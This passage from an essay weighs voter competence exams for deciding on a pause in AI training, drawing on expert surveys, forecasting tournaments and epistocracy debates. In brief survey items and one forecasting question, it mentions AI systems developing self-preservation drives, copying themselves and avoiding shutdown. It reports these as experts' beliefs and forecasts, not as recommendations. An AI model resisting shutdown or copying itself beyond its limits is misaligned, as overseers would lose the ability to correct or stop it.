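Examiners could bring back some of this material by asking about the dispute itself. "Roughly what share of researchers in this survey gave catastrophe a chance above 10%?" has a definite answer, and so does "Which of these is a reason that opponents of a pause give?" Such questions test whether voters know about the disagreement and understand both sides. They don't show who is right, and whoever picks the survey can still slant the impression it gives. Examiners could also give credit to people whose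 past forecasts came true, which doesn't require an answer key for the catastrophe question.

The harder practical problem is that examiners can mistake a disputed prediction for a fact. The claim "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" would fit easily into a true-or-false quiz. Many people would call it obviously true and others obviously false, and an examiner in either camp might not notice that informed people disagree.

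### Field's survey of AI experts

That statement comes from Severin Field's survey, which covers both what AI experts know about safety concepts and what they believe about the risks. Field ran the survey during a fellowship in Cambridge with ERA, a programme for AI safety research. Field emailed 1,090 people who had at least a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning or at least one peer-reviewed publication. Most had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the fellowship. About 10% (111 people) responded.

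The respondents first rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They then rated their agreement with nine statements about AI. Field had based these on the main objections to AI safety, which he used a language model to extract from 42 interviews with AI researchers. The survey software then randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read, and they rated the nine statements again. They also said when, if ever, humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

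Few of the experts knew the safety concepts well:

| Concept | What it means | Know it well or fairly well | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals lead to the same subgoals | 21% | 63% |
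| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what we would want if we were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

Field's abstract says that only 21% of the experts had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it at least fairly well and about another 16% knew a little about it. The experts also had gaps in their own field. More than 40% had never heard of empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in machine learning theory, or had only heard of it.

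The statements divided them. The group columns below give average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
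| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The abstract rounds the last figure to 78%. It is the highest level of agreement in the survey, but it doesn't mean 77% expect a catastrophe. Since 43% called the risks overstated, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

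Field finds that experts' beliefs fall into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can control, and they tend to want AGI sooner. Others expect future AI to be an agent that people may fail to control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the safety concepts. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% expected AI to remain a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

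Field acknowledges that the sample is small, that people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, and that only 87 respondents reached the final third of the survey. Some groups are very small. The published breakdown by profession fits 86 respondents better than 111, and every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so those averages probably come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship. The correlations are also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that the risks are overstated correlate at *r* = −0.23, so each accounts statistically for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

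### Does knowledge cause concern?

Field suggests that much scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research. If that is right, learning about instrumental convergence makes people more worried because the argument has some merit. An exam on such concepts would select people who already knew the argument, and those who studied for it would also tend to become more concerned. The electorate would then lean towards a pause because its members understood a reasonable argument for concern.

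The same correlation would appear if concern about AI came first, because people who already worry about AI read the safety literature and pick up its vocabulary, while sceptics have less reason to. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is probably believe in astrology more than most, but that doesn't show that everyone else is sceptical out of ignorance. In that case, an exam on safety concepts would select people for an opinion they already held. If Field's experts were the population and only the 23% who knew scalable oversight passed, the share who think we can always turn AI off would drop from 35% of the population to 15% of those who passed.

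Field's reading experiment offers a little evidence on whether exposure to the arguments raises concern. Some experts read a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the danger of misaligned AI, and others read a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. If exposure raised concern, the first group should have shifted more. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found no statistically significant effect. That fits the view that concern comes first, but the texts took less than five minutes to read, and so short a passage would be unlikely to overturn a professional's opinion.

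A longer treatment would be a better test. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard before and after the talk, and compared people by how familiar they already were with the subject. That design can show whether opinions change, but the audience chose to attend, so they may not be typical of the public. The most convincing study would recruit both sceptics and people worried about AI, randomly assign some of them to a full course, and test everyone's knowledge and concern at the end.

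It is also unclear whether Field measured knowledge, since the experts rated themselves. Markus and colleagues found almost no correlation (*r* = 0.04) between people's ratings of their own AI literacy and their scores on AICOS, and *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) reports a similar mismatch among teachers. Field's ratings are probably more accurate, because saying whether you know a term is easier than judging your general ability. Still, nobody checked whether the experts who claimed to know instrumental convergence could explain it.

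Both explanations are probably partly true, and examiners would have to write the exam without knowing how much each one contributes. As a precaution, they could describe an idea in plain words and ask what follows from it, as the battery question does, instead of asking for its name. This would give less of an advantage to people who have only picked up the vocabulary from blogs. Many of Field's experts seem to have had the idea of instrumental convergence without the label, since 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge while 63% barely knew the term.

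Adding more questions about machine learning could tilt the exam the other way. The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with the technical concepts, so an exam full of statistics would favour the unconcerned. Examiners could mix the two kinds of question, but no ratio would be neutral.

Test designers have a standard check for bias. They compare people who did equally well on the rest of an exam and see whether one group still does worse on a particular question. Examiners could run this check on supporters and opponents of a pause and drop any question with a large gap. If the gap exists only because worried people know more jargon, dropping the question would make the exam fairer. But if people worry because they understand the concepts, the check would remove questions that measure relevant knowledge.

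### How an answer key expires

Even a question about settled facts can become outdated. In July 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, gave 1,547 American adults a 20-question quiz on what AI can do. The newsletter article *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* reports that only 16% reached the pass mark of 12. One of the most common answers marked wrong, given by 79% of respondents, was that AI can write basic software programs by itself.

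Those 79% would be right today. If examiners re-marked that question using current facts, at least 79% of the respondents would gain a point and at most 21% would lose one. If the quiz had determined who could vote, some people might have lost their vote over an answer that became correct a few years later.

Some answers were doubtful even then. The newsletter reports that Andrew Ng, the AI researcher behind it, was unsure whether AI could read chest X-rays as well as a radiologist. He had contributed to research on a system that matched radiologists in the laboratory, but such systems often did worse outside it, so he leaned towards "don't know". A question is bad if experts can get it wrong because they know too much about the subject. GeekWire's *Survey suggests 84% of Americans are illiterate about AI* raised the question of who would write a national standard for AI literacy and keep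 it up to date.

A more recent case shows how quickly an answer key can go out of date. Suppose an exam asked whether AI had helped prove a famous open conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In 2025 the answer was no. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

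The answer "no" would have been correct on 19 November and wrong on the 22nd. Anyone who studied a booklet printed in October would have learned the wrong answer. The US citizenship exam has a similar problem when a new president takes office, but everyone knows the date of an inauguration in advance.

Because AI's abilities keep growing, an outdated answer key will also usually understate them. It therefore penalizes people who follow the news and rewards those who underestimate AI, who will probably see less need for a pause. An exam that isn't kept up to date would gradually tilt the electorate against a pause, even if nobody intended it.

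Expert opinion can go out of date too. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, but they answered before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Since Field defined AGI by its ability to do research, some of them may well answer differently now. Field warns that surveys only a few years old may no longer be valid. An examiner who used the 2025 figures to decide which predictions count as disputed could easily misclassify some of them.

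Markus and colleagues expect some of their test questions to become obsolete and call for periodic revision. *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test* notes that definitions, concepts and public familiarity are changing rapidly. Even a good question can include a wrong answer that becomes harder to dismiss each year. For example, *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults* quotes a validated test's question about what makes AI intelligent. The intended answer is presumably that AI acts rationally to achieve a goal, but another option is that AI "is at least as intelligent as humans".

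Examiners could put a date in the question so that its answer never changes. The answer to "By the end of 2025, had AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis?" will always be no. But a voter could get that right without knowing about a later proof, which is what matters for a decision now. Examiners could instead review the key just before each exam and cancel any question whose answer had recently changed. That would work if someone kept close watch, though every revision would give the people in charge another chance to influence who passes.

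Some kinds of question would go out of date faster than others. The arithmetic of expected loss will be the same in 50 years, and the meaning of instrumental convergence should change slowly. Legislatures can amend laws at any time, and what AI can do changes from month to month. An exam made up only of the durable questions would need little updating, but people whose knowledge of AI was three years out of date could still pass it.

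## Scoring forecasts when there is no answer key

An examiner cannot mark someone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, but can wait until next summer to check a forecast of what AI will be able to do by then. An exam could therefore skip the disputed predictions and ask for ones the examiner can soon check. Candidates would give a probability for each of, say, 50 possible developments in AI over the coming year, and the people with the most accurate forecasts would get to vote on a pause in AI training.

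Nobody appears to have proposed this for voters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) come closest in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which proposes forecasting tournaments on threats to humanity. One aim is to give the participants who contribute most a greater voice in policy debates.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any one question. Someone who correctly guessed that 60% of the exam's questions would turn out "yes" could do it by answering 60% to all of them.

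The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes,

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2,$$

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The person who answers 60% throughout gets 0.24.

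Suppose Ruth, who expected slow progress in AI, and Omar, who expected fast progress, answered five questions in the summer of 2025. The outcomes are real and come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. The squared errors are in brackets.

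| Question | Outcome | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI score at least 50% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025? | No (40%) | 10% (0.01) | 60% (0.36) |
| Will AI score at least 50% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025? | Yes (53%) | 20% (0.64) | 70% (0.09) |
| Will AI assist with at least 10% of work tasks by the end of 2025? | No (5.7%) | 10% (0.01) | 30% (0.09) |
| Will OpenAI and Anthropic have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of July 2026? | Yes ($100 billion) | 30% (0.49) | 80% (0.04) |
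| Will AI score at least 90% on FrontierMath by the end of September 2026? | Yes (94%) | 20% (0.64) | 60% (0.16) |
| **Brier score** | | **0.36** | **0.15** |

Omar wins easily, and Ruth would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

Under the Brier score, candidates do best on average by giving the probability they believe, which is not true of an exam on disputed predictions. If Omar thinks an event is 70% likely, he can expect a score of 0.21 if he answers 70%, 0.25 if he answers 50% and 0.30 if he answers 100%, where lower is better. A pass mark weakens this incentive. If the exam had a single question and a pass mark of 0.05, Omar would always fail by answering 70%, because his best possible score would be 0.09. If he answered 100%, he could expect a 70% chance of passing. Exaggerating helps less when there are more questions, but anyone who expects to fall just short still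 has a reason to gamble on extreme numbers.

Luck is a bigger problem. If every event on the exam has a 70% chance of happening, someone who answers 70% each time will beat someone who answers 60% by only 0.01 on average. It would take about 340 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error. Questions about AI are also far from independent. Omar beat Ruth on three of the five questions for much the same reason, that AI progressed quickly, so his win is closer to one correct forecast than to three.

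### A year without a catastrophe

Suppose one candidate puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 2%. Over 50 years at constant rates, the total risk would be about 5% by the first estimate and 64% by the second, so the two candidates could reasonably vote in opposite ways on a pause.

A year then passes without a catastrophe. The first candidate gave that outcome a probability of 99.9% and the second gave it 98%. The ratio of the two, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the quiet year favours the first candidate:

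$$\frac{0.999}{0.98} \approx 1.02, \qquad \left(\frac{0.999}{0.98}\right)^{10} \approx 1.21.$$

An observer who started out trusting both candidates equally should put 50.5% on the first after one quiet year and about 55% after ten. The odds in the first candidate's favour would take 120 quiet years to reach 10 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the second candidate by 20 to 1, but by then it would be too late to vote on preventing it.

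Adding the catastrophe to the exam anyway would make the exam worse. In a year without a catastrophe, the first candidate's squared error is 0.000001 and the second's is 0.0004, and someone who says the risk is zero beats them both. Even if the true risk were 2% a year, the second candidate, who got it right, would score worse than the first in 98 years out of 100.

The wording of such a question could also affect the answer more than the candidate's opinion does. In a public survey discussed in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, people who stated the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages.

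Smaller disasters would give examiners something to score sooner, but probably not soon enough. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gives such an event a 62% chance of happening by 2050. If it does happen, the chance that it happens by 2031 is only one in four.

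Karger and colleagues suggest a method called reciprocal scoring to avoid the wait. Organizers randomly split highly accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams can find out within days how well they did, even on a question about 2100. But the method measures only how well people predict one another's opinions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

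### How much 2030 reveals about 2100

Near-term questions might still help indirectly. If events before 2030 are good evidence about the danger by 2100, people who forecast those events well may also deserve more trust when they forecast the danger.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) measured how good that evidence is. They interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about which events would change their minds on AI risk, and turned the answers into 75 questions. They then asked eight superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments (mostly on geopolitics), how much the answer to each question would shift their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The five most informative of the popular AI questions from forecasting websites scored between 0.13% and 0.28%, on a scale where 100% means learning for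 certain whether the extinction will happen.

The best new question that would resolve by 2030 scored 3.55%. It asked whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives in some country, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. The study was very small, with eight people making quick guesses, but it suggests that the questions easiest to put on an exam carry almost no information about extinction.

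A longer study reached a similar result. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and argument. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group finished with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

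The two groups agreed about much of what an exam might ask. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. No result due by next summer would settle which starting point is better.

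### The 2022 tournament

The institute had already begun the largest test of whether people who are better at near-term forecasting should be trusted more about the long term. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They made forecasts, wrote explanations and could earn money by persuading one another.

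The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert put the chance by 2100 of a global catastrophe from any cause at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds. Superforecasters put the risk of catastrophe from AI alone at 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

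The experts were not representative of their professions. Commenters on the announcement noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI risk is common in that movement. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Three years later, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups. Overall, experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. On AI, both underestimated progress, and superforecasters did so by more:

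| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

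Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, which is the most important finding for a voter exam. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, which may help to explain this finding. If worried and unworried people give similar answers to the near-term questions, their scores on those questions cannot show which group is right about the distant future.

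The tournament provides limited evidence. Everyone in it was a fairly strong forecaster, which makes any correlation harder to detect, and most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. The experts did better on the AI questions and were also more worried, but this is weak evidence that an exam on AI alone would reveal more. All four results in the table reflect one development, faster progress than people expected, and expecting fast progress is different from expecting a catastrophe, as the 2023 sceptics showed.

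Reciprocal scoring would have had the opposite effect on an exam. In the tournament, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

### The expert panel

Since June 2025 the institute has also run a monthly survey on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as a mix of leading computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public also answer the questions. In the first three surveys, experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions and slightly faster progress than the superforecasters, and their forecasts differed little by type of expert.

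The outcomes of some of these forecasts are already known. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so the proof found with Claude in November 2026 settled the question more than a decade early. A forecast of 81% now has a squared error of 0.04, compared with 0.49 for a forecast of 30%.

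Todd, who is on the panel, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress the most, and that experts underestimated it less. That ranking may not last. When 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question about AI's impact again after nine months, the superforecasters raised their estimates about twice as much as the experts did. By then, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. An exam result from 2025 would already be a poor guide to who judges AI progress better.

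In May and June 2026 the panel forecast the catastrophe itself, defined as more than 10% of the world's population dying within five years because of AI. The overall figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026):

| Median expert's probability | If AI progress is slow | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
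| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

These numbers are the best argument for the indirect route, because the experts think the speed of progress before 2030 matters a great deal, and an exam can test how well people forecast it. But the experts put the risk by 2100 five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, while the worried and sceptical groups' estimates in 2023 differed by a factor of more than 160. The comparison is rough because the two studies define catastrophe differently, but agreement about speed would clearly leave most of that gap.

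AI forecasters show the same pattern. The best models now match superforecasters on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, their answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it is still unknown how fast forecasting skill declines on unusual kinds of question.

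### Who would pass a forecasting test

A forecasting test could screen out people who handle probabilities badly. In the 2022 tournament, a comparison group of educated members of the public scored below the typical participant by about the gap between the 3rd percentile and the median. A test that detected such a gap would exclude many people who are often certain and wrong, which is useful when voters have to judge a risk.

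A forecasting exam would be less good at finding people who understand AI. On the resolved questions, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules that a candidate could learn in an afternoon: assume nothing will change, or extend the current trend.

Candidates who filled in the forms at home could also copy an AI bot's answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin too small to be statistically significant. Examiners could prevent copying by supervising everyone and confiscating phones, but then candidates could not do research, which is a large part of good forecasting.

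A forecasting test would be less likely than an exam on safety concepts to select people for their opinions. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had good forecasting records in other studies with those who had poor ones, and found no systematic difference in how fast they expected AI to progress. For the same reason, passing would be little evidence of whose view of the catastrophe is correct. Nearly all of the worried experts and the superforecasters who argued for eight weeks in 2023 would probably pass, and they could still vote on opposite sides of a pause.

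## Whether people who pass would decide better

If the worried experts and the superforecasters of 2023 all passed an exam and then split over a pause in AI training, one side would be choosing the worse option, unless they disagreed only about values. So the case for a competence exam has to show both that an exam can find people who know more and that a vote among those people would produce better decisions than a vote among everybody. A well-made exam probably could find them, at least for the facts, concepts and evidence that an examiner can mark, but the second claim is much harder to show.

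### The will to vote well

Kogelmann thinks an exam could test some moral knowledge, but not the will to vote morally. Examiners couldn't ask whether eating meat is wrong, because moral experts disagree, but they could ask candidates to apply an ethical theory to a case. But an engineer with stock options in an AI company might write a flawless answer about imposing risks on strangers and then vote to protect the options.

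Examiners might look for outward signs of good motives instead. Philosophers who study whether ethics professors behave better than their colleagues have used signs such as giving to charity, donating blood and phoning one's parents. Kogelmann doubts that these signs reflect motives closely, since Americans can deduct charitable gifts from their taxes and poor people may have nothing to give.

Even a good sign of competence would stop working once people could earn a vote by showing it, just as a quiz would. In Kogelmann's example, if the government gave a vote to everyone who passed the exam and volunteered enough hours a month, people would start volunteering just to get the vote. The government could keep the criteria secret, but Kogelmann thinks it would be deeply objectionable to exclude citizens without telling them why.

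Kogelmann thinks people vote largely to express support for their side, much as sports fans buy tickets and shirts although their cheering rarely affects the score. So he thinks people might give up hours every month for a single vote, even though it almost never changes the result, just as they already queue at polling stations. In decisions about AI, a company that stood to lose billions from a pause could also give its employees time off to study and, if giving to a safety charity counted as a sign of good motives, pay for their donations. Safety organisations could do the same for their supporters.

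Brennan would say that motives need no test, because studies find that most people already vote for what they believe is good for the country. Kogelmann found that many of the studies Brennan cites looked at answers to opinion polls or views of the economy, not votes. The studies also show only that self-interest explains little, not that voters are moral. One found that white Americans who opposed busing children to other schools for racial integration did so mainly out of racial intolerance and conservatism.

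Voters who sincerely care about their country could still make bad decisions about AI. A catastrophe could kill people everywhere, so a public-spirited voter who chose to continue training to keep their country ahead would still endanger billions of foreigners who had no vote.

The philosopher Piero Moraro adds that people vote more selfishly in smaller electorates, where each vote is more likely to matter. Kogelmann rejects this as an argument against exams. In one experiment, a one-in-eleven chance of deciding the result was low enough for some otherwise selfish people to vote morally, and voters in an exam-selected national electorate would have a far smaller chance than that. The experiment gives less reason to expect moral voting in small bodies. If everyone else is equally likely to vote either way, a member of an 11-person council has about a one-in-four chance of casting the deciding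 vote. A group would need about 80 members for that chance to fall to one in eleven.

### Partly competent voters

Even if Kogelmann is right that no exam can find people with good motives, an exam could still exclude voters who are ignorant, irrational or unable to understand the issues. That would deal with three of Brennan's five kinds of bad electorate, which seems like an improvement.

Kogelmann replies that a car with two faults can crash more often than a car with five. If each of the five faults causes one crash in every 1,000 trips, and each of the two causes five, the car with fewer faults crashes twice as often. Likewise, the better electoral system is the one that makes unjust decisions less often. An electorate of people who passed might do worse if well-informed people had unusually weak moral motives, or if most of them came from one social group and voted for its interests.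 Kogelmann doesn't claim that either is true. He says that whether such an electorate would decide better is an empirical question that nobody has enough evidence to answer.

Researchers could at least begin to test whether people who pass an AI exam would decide better. They could give a sample of people the exam, then offer them a choice between keeping some money and spending it to protect strangers from a small risk. If high scorers were as generous as everyone else, one of Kogelmann's two worries would look weaker. Researchers would have to run the study before passing an exam gave anyone a vote, while people still had no reason to fake good motives.

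### Partisanship among the well informed

There is more evidence on how knowledgeable people reason, and much of it is discouraging. Gibbons (2022), in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, reviews it to defend epistocracy. People who know more about politics tend to be more partisan, partly because people who already support a side are keener to learn about politics. Partisans also do more motivated reasoning, which means looking for evidence they like and looking for flaws in evidence they don't.

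In experiments by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, the more knowledgeable participants sought out arguments for their own side, put more effort into attacking the other side's, and became more polarized. The philosopher Michael Hannon concludes that the people who know most about politics are the most likely to have their thinking corrupted by it.

One of Gibbons's replies is that these studies set a low bar for knowledge. Taber and Lodge asked 17 questions, such as what share of Congress can override a presidential veto, and counted the better-scoring half of their participants as knowledgeable. An Italian study used three questions. People who meet these standards might well pass a basic voter exam, so Gibbons accepts that the findings could count against such an exam. But they are weak evidence about someone with a deep knowledge of economics or political science,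 who might qualify for Brennan's veto council. Some evidence suggests that the very best informed resist partisanship better, but Gibbons concedes that nobody has shown that such experts are more rational.

He also warns against idealizing people who know little. Taber and Lodge attribute these people's lower bias to a lack of motivation and ability to defend their opinions, and found that the less knowledgeable two-thirds of their sample held views just as extreme as the top third. But if caring about politics makes people both informed and biased, an exam that selects informed people will still select biased ones, as Gibbons acknowledges.

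Gibbons also thinks critics overrate open-mindedness, since people should stick to their opinions when the evidence against them is weak. The participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament who kept their views on AI risk, for example, may have been stubborn, or they may have already heard every argument and taken it into account.

All of these studies are about party politics, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. Gibbons argues that partisan bias arises because political beliefs become part of how people see themselves. That seems at least as likely for people who have built a career on a belief about AI. Many of the best-informed people work for companies that build AI or for organisations that warn about it. In Field's survey, safety researchers and industry respondents differed widely on whether the risks are overstated.

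To screen out people who reason badly, Gibbons suggests testing whether candidates change their beliefs when the evidence goes against them, and whether they can state the best case for a view they oppose. In an exam on AI, an engineer at an AI company might have to argue for a pause and a safety researcher against one. This seems a good test, but it would be expensive. If marking took half an hour per candidate, 10 million candidates would take about 2,500 examiners a year to mark. Cheaper tests of general reasoning exist, but Gibbons cites work by Dan Kahan suggesting that people who do well on them may be more biased about politics.

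Gibbons therefore recommends such screening only for small bodies. He also favours institutions with a good record, such as independent central banks. The economist Garett Jones finds that these tend to have lower inflation and fewer financial crises than politically controlled ones. A body that ruled on AI pauses could not easily build such a record. If it approved every training run for ten years and nothing terrible happened, the outcome could be due to good judgment or luck.

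### When passing goes with something else

Ingham and Wiens generalize the worry about partisanship. They grant that knowledge makes a person more likely to vote correctly, but deny it follows that knowledgeable people are more likely to vote correctly than others. They draw an analogy to statins, which reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people already at high risk.

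In the same way, whatever leads people to learn about a subject may also affect how they vote on it. Suppose a pause in AI training really is the better option, and 200 people in a population of 1,000 are insiders, with jobs, friends or savings tied up in AI companies. Insiders are more likely to pass an AI exam and less likely to support a pause. Within each group, people who pass are 10 percentage points more likely to vote correctly than people who fail:

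| | Insiders | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| People who pass | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Passers who vote correctly | 40% | 70% | 52% |
| People who fail but would vote correctly | 30% | 60% | 58% |

Knowledge helps everybody in this example, yet people who pass vote correctly less often than people who fail, because 60% of passers are insiders. If only 50 insiders and 200 others had passed, 64% of passers would have voted correctly, compared with 54% of those who failed. So the exam's effect depends on who passes, even when the value of knowledge stays the same.

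Traits other than selfishness or prejudice could also be distorting. Ingham and Wiens imagine some voters who follow politics because they enjoy having their opinions confirmed, and others who are apathetic, with no strong prejudices but no reason to learn. A test of political facts would mostly select the first kind. Conscientiousness could matter too, because conscientious people tend to do better in education and, in some settings, also lean conservative. That lean might help or hurt depending on what is on the ballot.

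Loyalty to AI companies works the same way. If a pause were the worse option, insiders would look like excellent voters, even though they were voting out of loyalty and not on the merits. People at safety organisations might have the opposite bias and vote for a pause whatever the evidence. The two groups' votes would cancel out if equal numbers of each passed, but how many passed would depend on the mix of exam questions. The examiners couldn't tell which mix was better without already knowing whether a pause was a good idea.

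The simulated oracle corrects only for measured traits, so Ingham and Wiens think it has the same problem: census data don't include traits such as how much a person enjoys being proved right.

They don't object to experts in general. Engineers should choose between two designs for a bridge, because the traits that go with engineering knowledge mostly don't affect which design an engineer prefers. If an engineer has a financial interest in one design, the selection panel can exclude that person or require them to declare it. Some AI questions, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer, are like the choice between bridge designs. Whether to pause is more like ordinary politics. A state could bar employees of AI companies and safety organisations from the vote, but this would exclude many of the people who know most, and it would not cover people who used to work there or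 hope to.

Ingham and Wiens conclude that there is no reason to expect the average person who passes to vote better, and so no reason to take voter exams seriously as a practical proposal. They don't claim that universal suffrage would do better. Their conclusion may still be a little too strong. If we had no idea whether the traits an exam doesn't measure make votes better or worse, they would be as likely to help as to harm, and the benefit of knowledge would still give the exam a slight advantage. But with AI, we know that many people who would pass have a stake in the answer, so these traits are a real problem even though their effects go in both directions.

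### What the people who fail know

Méndez (2021) argues in *An Epistemic Problem for Epistocracy* that the people who pass the exam would also lack knowledge they need.

Brennan and Ahlstrom-Vij both think voters usually know what they want but often choose the wrong way to get it. Someone who wants less poverty may vote for a policy that increases it. Méndez accepts this, but separates a policy's content from its form, which is how the state carries it out. Well-informed people are better at choosing the content, but people's preferences about form come from their daily lives. An exam would select an elite with similar backgrounds, who would know little about how everyone else wants policies carried out. Méndez argues that this elite would be incompetent by Brennan's own standard, which seems to amount to having the relevant information.

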